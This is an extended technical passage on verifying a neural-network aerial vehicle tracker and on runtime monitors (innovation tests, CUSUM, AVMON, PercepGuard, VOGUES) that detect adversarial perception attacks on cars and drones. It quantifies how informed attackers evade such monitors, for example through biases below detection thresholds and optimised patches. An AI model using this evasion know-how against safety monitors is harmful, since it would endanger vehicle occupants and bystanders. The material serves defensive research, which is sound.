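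Attacks with a higher cost do not reliably do more damage. Track 3 has nearly twice the cost of track 11 but accumulates a deviation of only 7, against 530 for track 11. Track 1 has three times the cost of track 11 and ends in the same place. The costs of tracks 10 and 11 add up to exactly the 9.91 of track 9, as expected if each stands for separate detections that the attacker has to hide. If the published costs are averages over the window, as in the algorithm, the divisor is 2 and the lowest-cost successful attack takes a total effort of 13.62.

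The tolerances were chosen by judgement, but the two optimal values hardly depend on them. Any accumulated tolerance from 25 to 530 gives the same robustness of 6.81. The exact tolerance for recovery matters even less, because the final deviations are either below 0.1 or above 50. In this scene the tracker either returns to the car almost perfectly or follows something else. On tracks 4, 15 and 16 the other object ends up about 500 metres away, so it was probably oncoming traffic.

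On tracks 5 and 6, the tracker recovers from the attacks but is not robust to them. Both tracks accumulate a deviation of about 138, which exceeds the tolerance, but end within a tenth of a pixel of the original track. Unlike the two optimal values, the robustness result depends on the tolerance, and both tracks would pass if it were 140.

No track in this scene is robust but not resilient, but Huang and colleagues give an example from another scene, where the deviation slowly grows but stays under a fixed limit at every step. Their formal definition limits the accumulated deviation instead, but it also allows such a track. For example, a track that drifts away by one more pixel in each of the last 12 frames accumulates a deviation of 78, well within the tolerance, and ends 12 pixels from where it should be.

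### The peak that comes after the attack

The resilience value of 53.65 is hard to interpret because the written definition covers only the attack window, from $l$ to $u$, while the published peaks evidently cover the whole track. On track 11, the peak equals the final deviation, so it occurs at step 19, eleven steps after the attack ended.

A track that has switched to another car usually keeps moving away from the target, so its peak is just the distance between the two cars when the recording stops. A longer recording could therefore raise the resilience value without any change in the tracker. Limiting the peak to the attack window would remove this effect, but the value for track 11 could then drop below 30.51, the peak of a track that recovers. The interval between 30.51 and 53.65 is therefore not a safe estimate of the point beyond which a track cannot recover.

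Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who keeps the peak deviation at or below 30.51 can rely on the tracker to recover. Every track in the tree with a peak that low does recover, but the threshold is hard to use in operation. The deviation is measured from the unattacked track, which nobody has during an attack. Even if the defender could measure it, the peak is known only afterwards, so a reading of 20 pixels might belong to a track that is about to return or to one on its way to 900.

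### In what sense the result is a proof

Formal verification normally means a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification in every case the model covers. The enumeration qualifies as formal verification for the filter alone because, given the detections in the scene and how hard each one is to hide, the tree contains every track that an attacker can produce by hiding detections in the chosen window. Sun and colleagues made a weaker claim for their earlier tests with DeepConcolic, comparing them to conventional software testing, which does not guarantee correctness.

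The weak point of this robustness measure is how it estimates the size of the image changes an attack needs. Huang and colleagues calculate these sizes with DeepConcolic and a second search algorithm, DeepFool, which looks for a short path to the network's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where its answer changes. A successful search shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller change would fail. The 6.81 is therefore an upper limit on the true robustness, whereas a defender needs a lower limit. A better attack algorithm could halve the sizes found along track 11, and the measured robustness would drop to about 3.4 although the tracker had not changed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different attack algorithms give different results and say that they chose popular and powerful ones for this reason.

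A lower limit would require a proof about the network itself, and tools for such proofs exist. *NNV* (Johnson, 2020) presents software that computes the set of outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs. Its exact method is sound and complete, so it never certifies an unsafe network and never rejects a safe one. Its approximate method is only sound, because the set it computes may be larger than the real one. The case studies were a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and an adaptive cruise control system. Such a tool could in principle establish that no image change below a given size hides a particular car.

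Cameras make this much harder. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues call the formal verification of networks that work directly on camera images extremely challenging, because the permitted images are difficult to describe as mathematical constraints and the networks can have millions of neurons. The aerial tracker may be an easier case than most, since its classification network takes only 21 by 21 pixels from each of four frames, or 1,764 numbers. However, successive steps share some of these frames, so a change to one image can affect several later detections, and adding up the changes needed at each step separately may overstate what the attacker has to do.

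The detections in the tree also limit the result. Huang and colleagues argue that only moving objects reach the network, so the possible false measurements form a finite list. This is an advantage over a sensor whose error can take any value. The argument holds for the attacker they assume, who can only hide vehicles. The tree has no branch for a detection that the attacker has shifted or invented, and an attack of that kind could succeed with a value below 6.81.

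Finally, the tree covers only one car in one scene. If the neighbouring car had been 10 pixels further back, the branches would differ, and the robustness and resilience values might too. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) takes a broader approach for a robot that a neural network steers by LiDAR. It divides the robot's workspace into regions and builds a finite model with a simulation relation to the original system, which means that every behaviour of the real system has a counterpart in the model. A proof of safety for the model therefore also holds for the robot, and the method returns a whole set of safe starting positions. The 17 tracks provide no comparable guarantee for another car, even on the same road. The enumeration does provide concrete failures, which Huang and colleagues used to design safeguards that they then tried on the same scene.

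### What robustness means to a safety engineer

In machine learning, robustness usually means resistance to adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues extend this idea from a single output to a track over time. Their definitions of robustness and resilience are the same for a network that produces only one output, because the accumulated, peak and final deviations are then equal and there is no time to recover.

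Software engineers who build safety-critical systems use "robustness" differently. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary that Huang and colleagues cite defines it as the ability to function correctly with invalid inputs. An adversarial image is valid in this sense, because it has the right size and format and would pass any check for a corrupted file. The racing drone that finished its laps with half of its images damaged was robust in the engineering sense, but that flight is no evidence that it would withstand an adversarial example.

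The same vocabulary does not define resilience. Huang and colleagues take their comparison from other work in software engineering, where a resilient system withstands the failure of a critical component and recovers in good time. Their own measure covers only altered images. They leave internal failures, such as a wrong value in the filter's noise settings or a faulty neuron in the network, to future work, and they urge machine learning researchers to align their terms with the established ones. Until those terms match, a certification engineer who reads a robustness of 6.81 for the tracker in a safety report could mistake it for evidence about broken cameras and corrupted data, which the study did not test.

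## Monitors that test the filter's innovations and uncertainty

A monitor cannot measure a track's deviation during an attack, so it must rely on quantities the filter already computes, mainly the innovation and the covariance.

### Testing a single innovation

The simplest monitor tests the normalised innovation squared, $D_k^2 = y_k^{T} S_k^{-1} y_k$, in every frame. If the filter's model is linear and correct, and all noise is Gaussian with the covariances the filter assumes, then $D_k^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom, where $m$ is the number of measured quantities. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of $m$ independent standard normal variables, and its mean is $m$.

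*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) states that the test works during operation because it does not require the true position. A related quantity, the normalised estimation error squared, compares the estimate with the true state, so engineers can use it only where they know that state, as in a simulation.

The monitor raises an alarm when $D_k^2$ exceeds a threshold $h_\alpha$. An honest measurement exceeds this threshold with probability $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate. For a position in an image, $m = 2$ and the formula is simple:

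$$\Pr(D_k^2 > h) = e^{-h/2}, \qquad h_\alpha = -2\ln\alpha$$

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives a threshold of 9.21. For a settled aerial track, the monitor then raises an alarm when the nearest detection is more than 26 pixels from the prediction. The rate applies to each test, so how often an operator gets a false alarm depends on the frame rate. At the aerial camera's 1.25 frames a second, a false alarm would occur about every 80 seconds. At the racing drone's 90 frames a second, the same threshold would produce almost one a second. Limiting the drone's false alarms to one an hour would require a threshold of about 25.

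Now suppose that an attack or a fault shifts the measurement by a bias $a$, while the prediction is still sound. The normalised innovation squared then follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose noncentrality parameter measures the size of the bias relative to the expected spread of the innovation:

$$\lambda = a^{T} S_k^{-1} a$$

Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, use this distribution to calculate the probability that the test raises no alarm, which is its cumulative distribution function at $h_\alpha$. For two measured quantities, the probability of an alarm is

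$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda/2}\frac{(\lambda/2)^j}{j!}\; e^{-h_\alpha/2}\sum_{i=0}^{j}\frac{(h_\alpha/2)^i}{i!}$$

With no bias, only the $j = 0$ term remains, and the result is the false-alarm rate. The following values are for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a settled aerial track whose innovation has a variance of about 75 square pixels on each axis.

| Bias (pixels) | Noncentrality $\lambda$ | Probability of an alarm |
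|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 14% |
| 20 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 30 | 12.0 | 72% |
| 40 | 21.4 | 96% |

A bias has to reach about 25 pixels, or 13 metres on the ground, before the test detects it half the time. After two skipped updates, the innovation variance rises to about 290, so a bias of 30 pixels has a $\lambda$ of only 3.1, and the probability of an alarm drops from 72 to 15 per cent. The test is therefore weakest after missed detections, when the filter is also most likely to accept the wrong car.

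An engineer can also use the average of many innovations to check the filter's settings. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average by the number of measured quantities, which should give a value close to one. A larger value means the filter is overconfident or its estimates are biased, and a smaller value means it overestimates its errors. Overestimated errors weaken security because they inflate $S_k$ and reduce $\lambda$ for every attack.

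### Adding up small errors

A bias of 10 pixels hardly stands out in one frame, but the evidence accumulates if it continues. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, analyse a test that sums the last $\ell$ values:

$$w_k = \sum_{i=k-\ell+1}^{k} D_i^2$$

If the model is exact, successive innovations are independent, so $w_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m\ell$ degrees of freedom. The designer picks the false-alarm rate and reads the threshold from that distribution. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) uses the same idea with a time average instead of a sum.

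For ten frames of image positions, the 1 per cent threshold is 37.6. If every innovation in those frames has a bias of 10 pixels, the sum has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. Testing each frame separately, with thresholds set to give the same 1 per cent overall chance of a false alarm, would detect the bias in only about 10 per cent of cases. Successive sums in a sliding window share most of their terms, so a single large error from ordinary noise can cause false alarms in several frames in a row.

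The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total $C_k$ and subtracts a constant $b$ at each step:

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + D_k^2 - b)$$

When the total passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The constant $b$ has to be at least $m$, because otherwise the total would grow even without an attack. With $m = 2$ and $b = 2.5$, a measurement that has not been attacked lowers the total by 0.5 on average, unless the total is already zero. A bias of 10 pixels raises the total by 0.84 per frame and a bias of 20 pixels raises it by 4.85, so larger errors trigger the alarm sooner.

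Tunga and colleagues describe false alarms by the average run length, which is the expected number of measurements without faults or attacks before the first alarm, and the inverse of the false-alarm rate. For the cumulative sum, no exact formula links the threshold to this rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) therefore approximates the sum by a Markov chain, a model in which the next value depends only on the current one, and computes the threshold numerically.

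These calculations assume that the bias stays in the innovation, but in the aerial tracker it doesn't. If every detection lies 15 pixels ahead of the car, the average innovation is 15 pixels in the first frame, almost zero in the second and about −5 pixels in the next two, and then it fades. A test over a ten-frame window covering the whole episode has only about a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 14 per cent for a single test on the first frame. The filter can also absorb a bias that grows at a constant rate, because such a bias looks like a slightly different velocity.

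Tunga and colleagues derive their results for systems that return to a resting state when left alone, and they simulate a chemical reactor. The motion model of such a system keeps pulling the prediction back towards that state, so part of a constant sensor bias remains in the innovation permanently. A car has no resting position, so windowed and cumulative tests are most useful on a robot when the prediction comes from something other than the suspect measurements.

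### AVMON and better predictions

A test also becomes more sensitive if the prediction improves, because a smaller innovation variance gives a larger $\lambda$ for the same bias. Halving the standard deviation quadruples $\lambda$. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a monitor for ground vehicles and drones. The monitor uses an extended Kalman filter with noise covariances tuned to recorded drives. A neural network predicts the filter's remaining error, for example in a sharp turn, and the monitor subtracts this prediction from the innovation. A change-detection algorithm that gives more weight to recent values then determines whether to raise an alarm.

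On a closed track with turns, the original filter's prediction error averaged 1.77 metres, with a maximum of 8.92. Tuning the covariances reduced the average to 1.06 metres and the maximum to 6.46, and adding the network reduced them to 0.16 and 0.49. On a straight track, the original filter was already accurate to 8 centimetres on average, so it had little room for improvement.

Abdo and colleagues compared AVMON with SAVIOR, an earlier monitor that combines an extended Kalman filter with a cumulative-sum test. When they added a bias to a ground vehicle's GPS position, SAVIOR detected only biases of more than 5 metres, while AVMON also detected biases below 1 metre. In drone tests, AVMON raised alarms 0.6 seconds earlier on average. It detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, and SAVIOR would have needed a rate above 30 per cent to detect as many.

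The GPS comparison records each range of biases only as detected or not detected, and no monitor can detect every bias below 1 metre, because some are smaller than the sensor's noise. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the learned correction may lose accuracy in conditions the training data did not cover. An attacker who stays just below AVMON's threshold still moves the vehicle off course, but more slowly.

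### Monitoring the position uncertainty

The monitor that Huang and colleagues added to the aerial tracker does not test the size of the innovation. It follows the total variance of the estimated position, $\tau_k = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{ll})$, where $\Sigma_{ll}$ is the part of the covariance matrix that concerns location. The monitor then computes

$$\Gamma_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_k \le \tau_{k-1} \\ 0 & \text{if } \tau_k > \tau_{k-1} \end{cases}$$

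and raises an alarm when $\Gamma_k = 0$. The reasoning is that the variance of a well-designed filter falls towards a stable value as long as measurements keep arriving, so a rise points to a skipped update.

In the aerial tracker, $\tau$ is about 33 square pixels on a settled track. It rises to about 100 after one skipped update and to about 253 after a second.

The covariance in this tracker does not depend on the measured values, so a detection 15 pixels from the prediction reduces $\tau$ as much as one exactly at the prediction. The covariance monitor therefore responds to missing detections but not to wrong detections that the filter accepts. An innovation test could at least register the 15-pixel difference.

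When the attack hides the target for three frames and a second car follows 30 pixels behind, the monitor raises an alarm in each of the first two frames. In the third, the filter accepts the second car, $\tau$ drops from 253 to 46, and the alarm stops just as the track moves to the wrong car. With a neighbouring car 15 pixels to the side, the filter never skips an update, so the monitor raises no alarm.

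Huang and colleagues limit their claim for the monitor to scenes with little traffic, where hiding the target usually leaves no detection inside the gate. They show a smooth uncertainty curve for one track without an attack and a curve with a spike for one attacked track. In the scene with 17 tracks, the monitor flags the tracks on which the filter skipped an update during the attack, and the researchers need joint filters to rule out the rest.

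They also suggest using the same quantity as a sign of recovery, because they take a variance that is shrinking towards its stable value as evidence that the system is coping with the failure. The example with the second car contradicts this, because after the third frame the variance settles smoothly while the tracker follows the wrong vehicle.

### How often the covariance monitor would raise a false alarm

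Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the monitor, but the gate allows an estimate. Even if the filter's model is exact, $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent, of the target's own detections have a normalised innovation squared above 4 and fail the gate. With no other car inside the gate, each rejection causes a skipped update and an alarm. The probability of at least one alarm in 20 frames without an attack is

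$$1 - (1 - e^{-2})^{20} \approx 0.95$$

This leaves out the one vehicle in nine that the network misses anyway. If those misses were independent of each other and of the gate, the filter would skip an update in about 23 per cent of frames. At this rate the monitor would raise a false alarm every 3.5 seconds on average, and more than 99 per cent of clean 20-frame tracks would have at least one false alarm.

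The actual rate may be lower, because fewer detections fail the gate if the real errors are smaller than the filter assumes. The filter allows for a standard deviation of 5 pixels in the measured position, which is half the length of a vehicle in these images, and for frequent changes of speed. The smooth curve that Huang and colleagues show without an attack fits this explanation, since a perfectly matched filter would produce a 20-frame track without a rejection only about 5 per cent of the time. A single track isn't enough to settle the question, but it could be settled by counting alarms on the dataset's many annotated vehicles with no attack.

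The monitor also has no margin for small increases in $\tau$. After one skipped update, with every later detection accepted, $\tau$ goes from 100 to 41.7, 34.2 and 33.3, and then rises to 33.4. Under the rule as written, this rise triggers a second alarm. Ignoring increases of less than a few square pixels would prevent the second alarm without affecting the detection of skipped updates.

Requiring two skipped updates in a row would reduce false alarms much further, to about 5 per cent of frames on the same assumptions. But the monitor would then miss any attack that needs only one missing detection, including some that permanently move the track to another car.

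### How gating distorts the innovation test

Gating creates a separate problem for innovation tests. Many systems compute the normalised innovation squared only for measurements that the filter has accepted, after the gate has already rejected those with large values. In the aerial tracker, every accepted measurement has a value of at most 4, so a test with the standard 1 per cent threshold of 9.21 can never raise an alarm on them, however strong the attack.

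Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, derives how much the gate shrinks the innovations of a filter that is working perfectly. Let $g$ be the largest normalised innovation squared that the gate accepts. The covariance of the accepted innovations is then $\gamma S_k$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D^2 \mid D^2 \le g\right]$$

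The factor $\gamma$ is always below one and depends only on the gate and the number of measured quantities. With two quantities and a gate that accepts a share $P_g$ of honest measurements, it becomes

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{(1-P_g)\ln(1-P_g)}{P_g}$$

A gate that accepts 95 per cent of measurements multiplies the mean normalised innovation squared by 0.84, reducing it from 2 to 1.69. The aerial tracker's gate accepts 86.5 per cent and multiplies the mean by 0.69, reducing it to 1.37.

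Choosing the nearest detection shrinks the innovations further, because the tracker takes the smallest of several values. In Or's calculation for the 95 per cent gate, two detections inside the gate reduce the mean to 0.91, and ten reduce it to 0.19. The reduction is probably smaller in traffic, because Or assumes that all the candidates scatter around the prediction as the target's own detections do, and other cars are more spread out.

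An engineer who compares the accepted innovations with the nominal mean of 2 will wrongly conclude that the filter overstates its errors, and software that tunes itself from these values makes the same mistake. In simulations by Or of 1,200 tracks of 120 steps, with a correct model and a 95 per cent gate, standard tuning reduced the assumed measurement noise to 0.80 times its true value. This narrowed the gate and lowered the share of accepted measurements from 93.6 to 91.0 per cent. When the tuning first divided each value by $\gamma$, the assumed noise ended at 1.04 times its true value and the acceptance rate at 93.9 per cent.

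The correction also reduced the average position error from 4.89 to 4.14, but the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that it improves the noise setting is much stronger than the evidence that it improves position accuracy. Even with fixed, correct settings, a gate designed to reject 5 per cent of genuine measurements rejected 6.4 per cent, probably because a filter that has just discarded a genuine measurement has a larger error than its covariance implies. The estimate of 13.5 per cent for the aerial tracker may therefore be slightly too low for frames that follow a rejection.

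Dividing by $\gamma$ corrects the mean but does not restore the large values that the gate removed. In the aerial tracker, the largest accepted value becomes 4 / 0.69, or 5.8, which is still below the threshold of 9.21. A monitor could instead use the undivided values and set its threshold to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of those accepted. That threshold would be 3.88, so the test would respond only to detections in a ring at the edge of the gate, between 17.0 and 17.3 pixels from the prediction.

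The gate also weakens tests that sum values over a window. Ten accepted values add up to 13.7 on average and to at most 40, so their sum would almost never exceed the standard threshold of 37.6. A suitable threshold has to come from the truncated distribution or from a simulation that includes the gate.

An innovation test could instead use the nearest detection before gating. For this tracker, a test with a threshold of 4 would raise an alarm whenever that detection lies outside the gate, which is exactly when the filter skips an update. On a settled track, the covariance monitor is therefore equivalent to this test if the test also treats an empty image as a failure, which explains the monitor's high false-alarm rate. A threshold of 9.21 would reduce false alarms, but it would also raise no alarm when the target is missing and another car is between 17 and 26 pixels away. Neither threshold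 flags a wrong car inside the gate.

### Bounding the risk without an alarm

A biased measurement can pass any of these tests, so the absence of an alarm does not show that a measurement is correct. Yan and colleagues account for this in a monitor that estimates the probability that an unauthorised drone is inside a no-fly zone or the safety margin around it. The monitor calculates which biases could be present without triggering an alarm and reports the highest risk that any of them allows.

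This approach requires two kinds of observation. A vulnerable sensor, which an attacker may bias, reports the drone's position every 0.2 seconds. A protected but noisier sensor reports once a second. Only the protected observations update the filter, so a false measurement from the vulnerable sensor cannot shift later predictions. The innovations therefore do not fade as they do in the aerial tracker.

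At each step the monitor computes the innovation $y_k$ of the vulnerable measurement and applies the ordinary test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Whatever the result, it then collects all the biases that are consistent with the measurement and physically possible:

$$\mathcal{C}_k = \left\{ a : (y_k - a)^{T} S_k^{-1} (y_k - a) \le h_\delta,\ \lVert a \rVert \le a_{\max} \right\}$$

The first condition keeps a bias if the innovation would look normal after the bias is subtracted. The second excludes biases larger than the attacker can cause, a limit the designer has to know beforehand. For each remaining bias, the monitor corrects the position estimate and calculates the probability that the drone is inside the zone. It reports an upper bound on the largest of these probabilities, or 1 if no bias remains.

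If the assumptions hold, the set contains the true bias with probability $1-\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.5 per cent and another 0.5 per cent allowed for numerical error, the monitor has at most a 1 per cent chance of underestimating the risk at a given step. This guarantee applies before the result of the alarm test is known. Among measurements that raise no alarm, the set contains the true bias with probability at least $1 - \delta/q$, where $q$ is the probability that this bias raises no alarm. In the aerial example, a bias of 40 pixels has a $q$ of 4.2 per cent, so the guarantee falls from 99.5 to 88 per cent when that bias raises no alarm.

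In the experiments, the largest permitted bias was 18 millimetres, and the vulnerable sensor's noise had a standard deviation of 6 millimetres. Even with a perfect prediction, $\lambda$ is only 9 and the alarm probability is 55 per cent. A single test would therefore miss the largest bias nearly half the time, and smaller biases more often.

Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with simpler designs in 1,000 simulated runs under each of 100 conditions. During attacks, their monitor underestimated the risk in 0.03 per cent of assessments, against 28.0 per cent for a filter that discards measurements after an alarm. A version that used the cautious bound only after an alarm was only slightly better than the filter, at 27.3 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from using the cautious bound at steps without an alarm.

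These rates count every underestimate, however small. In a separate test with four layouts of no-fly zones, Yan and colleagues counted only underestimates of more than one percentage point. The filter that discards measurements after an alarm underestimated the risk by that much in 2.2 per cent of assessments, and the new monitor never did. This advantage is smaller but more relevant to an operator. In exchange, the new monitor overestimated the risk by about 4 percentage points on average.

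The protected sensor was essential. When Yan and colleagues let the attacked measurements update the filter in a test with a strong, well-concealed attack, the set contained the true bias only 53 per cent of the time, compared with at least 99 per cent when the filter used only protected observations.

They also ran the monitor during indoor flights of a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. Overhead motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and they added biases to the vulnerable channel. With eight zones, an assessment typically took 5 milliseconds, well within the 200 milliseconds between measurements. The flights show that the method runs on data from a real vehicle, but the comparison rates come from simulations, where the true risk can be calculated.

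The method does not transfer directly to the aerial tracker, which has no protected sensor. A small limit on the bias would also be wrong there, because a switch to another car can displace the measurement by 30 pixels or more. A larger limit would be safe but less informative. Yan and colleagues show that without any physical limit, the monitor's upper bound on risk depends only on the prediction from the protected observations.

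## Monitors that check perception against physics, context and other sensors

An innovation test checks only positions, so it cannot detect that a network has labelled a car as a person. To catch such errors, engineers compare the network's output with something else that should agree with it. A consistency monitor computes a score $r(a,b)$ for how badly two quantities $a$ and $b$ disagree, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $h$.

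The choice of $a$ and $b$ determines which attacks the monitor can detect. An attack that changes neither quantity, or changes both so that they still agree, triggers no alarm however much harm it does. Published monitors mostly compare an object's label with its motion, each output with earlier ones, one sensor or module with another, or a network's internal activity with its usual activity.

### A label against the object's motion

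*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a monitor for self-driving cars. It addresses attacks that change an object's label. For example, an attack could make the car in front appear to be a person, which could cause hard braking on a motorway.

For each tracked object, the detector supplies a label $c$ and a bounding box in every frame. PercepGuard passes the centre, height and width of each box to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the earlier boxes. The network estimates the probability of each class from the boxes alone, and the most probable class becomes a second label $c'$. From the fifth frame onwards, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever $c' \ne c$. The boxes are enough to tell classes apart because a pedestrian's box is tall and narrow and drifts towards the edge of the image as the car passes, while the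 box of another car ahead stays near the centre.

PercepGuard's main test used BDD100K, a set of 40-second driving videos at five frames a second. It raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean tracks, and on 8 per cent in the Carla driving simulator. These rates are per track, and each video contains about 81 objects. If the 5 per cent rate held for all of them, a car would get about four false alarms in 40 seconds.

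Man and colleagues give the delay as 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But at the frame rate of their data, five frames take a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. A faster camera would shorten the delay, but the boxes would move much less between frames than they do in the training data.

PercepGuard detected at least 99.6 per cent of successful attacks by attackers who did not know about it. Man and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of PercepGuard and optimised the attack for both the wrong label and a box sequence to match it. They also tested a version of PercepGuard that uses the car's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. These are the detection rates for the largest altered patch, 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image.

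| What the attacker controls | Knows the monitor | Data | Velocities used | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No | BDD100K | No | 100% |
| Camera | Yes | BDD100K | No | 85.7% |
| Camera | Yes | Carla | Yes | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Yes | Carla | Yes | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | Yes | Carla | Yes | 85.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | Yes | Carla | Yes | 72.7% |

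Man and colleagues credit the velocities with raising detection from 86 to 99 per cent. The two figures come from different datasets, one real and one simulated, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the velocities. The explanation is still plausible, since a person would not keep pace with a car at 40 miles an hour. Comparisons within the simulation are sounder, and show that the car's own speed matters more than the LiDAR's relative velocity. The network can partly infer relative velocity from the changing size of the box.

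Patch size also affects detection. When the attacker could alter everything in the scene except the sky, PercepGuard without velocities detected 42 per cent of attacks on BDD100K. The version with velocities detected 97 per cent in simulation.

In physical tests with a screen mounted on a truck and with a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, including all those by informed attackers. The two misses involved pictures of people shown while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal walking speed. The size of the screen limited the optimised patches to 20 by 20 pixels, a size at which PercepGuard had also detected nearly 99 per cent of informed attacks on BDD100K. The physical tests therefore provide little evidence about how it would perform against the larger patches that evaded it on BDD100K.

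### Later tests of PercepGuard

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences in which cars appeared as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.781, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own method. With equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences, a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would give an F1 of 0.97, so PercepGuard seems to have done worse here than in its original tests. However, F1 depends on the mix of sequences, and a paper proposing a competing defence is not a neutral source.

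Two other studies tested PercepGuard against attacks that do not change the object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts bounding boxes to mislead a car about where other vehicles are heading. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The *FlyTrap* attack draws a drone towards its target by making the tracked box too small, and PercepGuard flagged it in only 2.8 per cent of cases on average.

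Both rates are below PercepGuard's 5 per cent false-alarm rate on clean driving videos. The comparison is not exact for FlyTrap, because its single-object videos also produced fewer false alarms than that. Neither result contradicts the original claim. In both attacks the label was correct and the boxes still moved like those of the labelled object, so the relation that PercepGuard checks still held.

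*PhySense*, a successor monitor by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of consistency reasoning to detect misclassification and aims to be fast enough for real-time use.

### An object's parts against its track

A false track can also move as a real car would. To detect such a track, *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the object's parts are where the tracker places the object. A pedestrian should have a head, torso and limbs inside the tracked box, and a car should have wheels and bumpers.

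VOGUES crops each object from the image and passes it to a pose estimator, a network that locates up to 20 points on a vehicle. It draws a box around the points and compares it with the tracker's boxes using intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value of at least 0.5 counts as a possible match. The monitor raises an alarm unless it can pair every tracked object with a different set of points of the same class, with nothing left over.

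If the pairing succeeds, a second check compares the parts with their earlier positions. A recurrent network predicts how they should move and scores the new arrangement between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 also triggers an alarm. This check is meant to catch an attacker who fools the pose estimator as well, since the resulting figure often has limbs in impossible positions.

On digitally attacked footage, VOGUES detected 99.5 per cent of attacks on pedestrians and all attacks on vehicles. The rates were identical for every type of attack because none of the attacks affected the pose estimator, so they mainly measure how reliably the estimator finds the parts of an undisturbed object. In physical tests, VOGUES detected every attack on pedestrians and about 91 per cent of those on vehicles. It missed attacks on vehicles that were distant and in deep shadow.

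The simulated hijackings moved the tracked box by 200 pixels, which is easy to detect. The threshold of 0.5 leaves room for smaller displacements. If a box of the correct size moves sideways by a fraction $f$ of its width, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-f}{1+f}$$

This stays at or above 0.5 when $f \le 1/3$. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, the track could be 60 centimetres off without triggering this check, even with a perfect pose estimator. A box with the right centre but only 71 per cent of the true height and width would also pass. A drone that keeps the box at a fixed size would then follow at 7 metres instead of 10.

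In FlyTrap's tests, VOGUES raised more alarms under attack than during normal tracking. FlyTrap attributes the increase to the attack not fooling the object detector consistently across frames and videos, so a more consistent attack might raise fewer alarms.

False alarms occurred in 1.78 per cent of driving samples and 2.98 per cent of surveillance samples. Muller and colleagues give an overall rate of 3.29 per cent, but an overall rate cannot be higher than both of the two rates it combines. Weighted by the number of samples, it should be about 2.35 per cent. The processing stages take about 71 milliseconds in total on a laptop.

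An informed attacker with unlimited control over the image can always evade VOGUES. According to the abstract, this requires changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks, but in the experiments the increase was 49.9 per cent over an attack that ignores the monitor. Without the second check, the increase was 21.9 per cent. In 40 simulated driving videos where the attacker could alter only surfaces within a projector's reach, the success rate fell by just 15 percentage points. VOGUES detected all the informed attacks that succeeded physically, but the researchers' small projector could not produce strong enough changes. They estimate that a projector costing about 13,000 dollars could at night.

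### Each output against the previous ones

A simpler approach is to flag sudden changes, but ordinary detectors also flicker. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) therefore proposes an alarm only when an inconsistency persists. Let $D_i$ be an inconsistency score for frame $i$ and $\theta$ its threshold. The rule amounts to

$$y = \prod_i \mathbf{1}[D_i > \theta]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a single normal frame cancels the alarm. (The published formula uses the signum function, which is −1 below the threshold. Two normal frames would then multiply to +1 and trigger an alarm, which is surely not the intention.) If 5 per cent of clean frames exceeded the threshold independently, three in a row would do so only about once in 8,000 cases. Real errors cluster, so the actual benefit is smaller.

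The false-box attack by Jia and colleagues took only two or three frames, so a monitor that waited for their tracker's limit of 60 frames would miss it. This attack is a counterexample to the paper's argument that short attacks are harmless because trackers keep a track alive through brief gaps.

More recent designs replace the fixed rule with a learned one. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to check seven frames of perception data for contradictions. In one case study, the first three frames contain a stop sign, and the attacker then changes its label to a speed limit. The HUDSON system detects the change and slows the car down. Detecting the change requires clean frames for comparison. If the attack starts when the sign first comes into view, the label never changes, and only the context could reveal the error.

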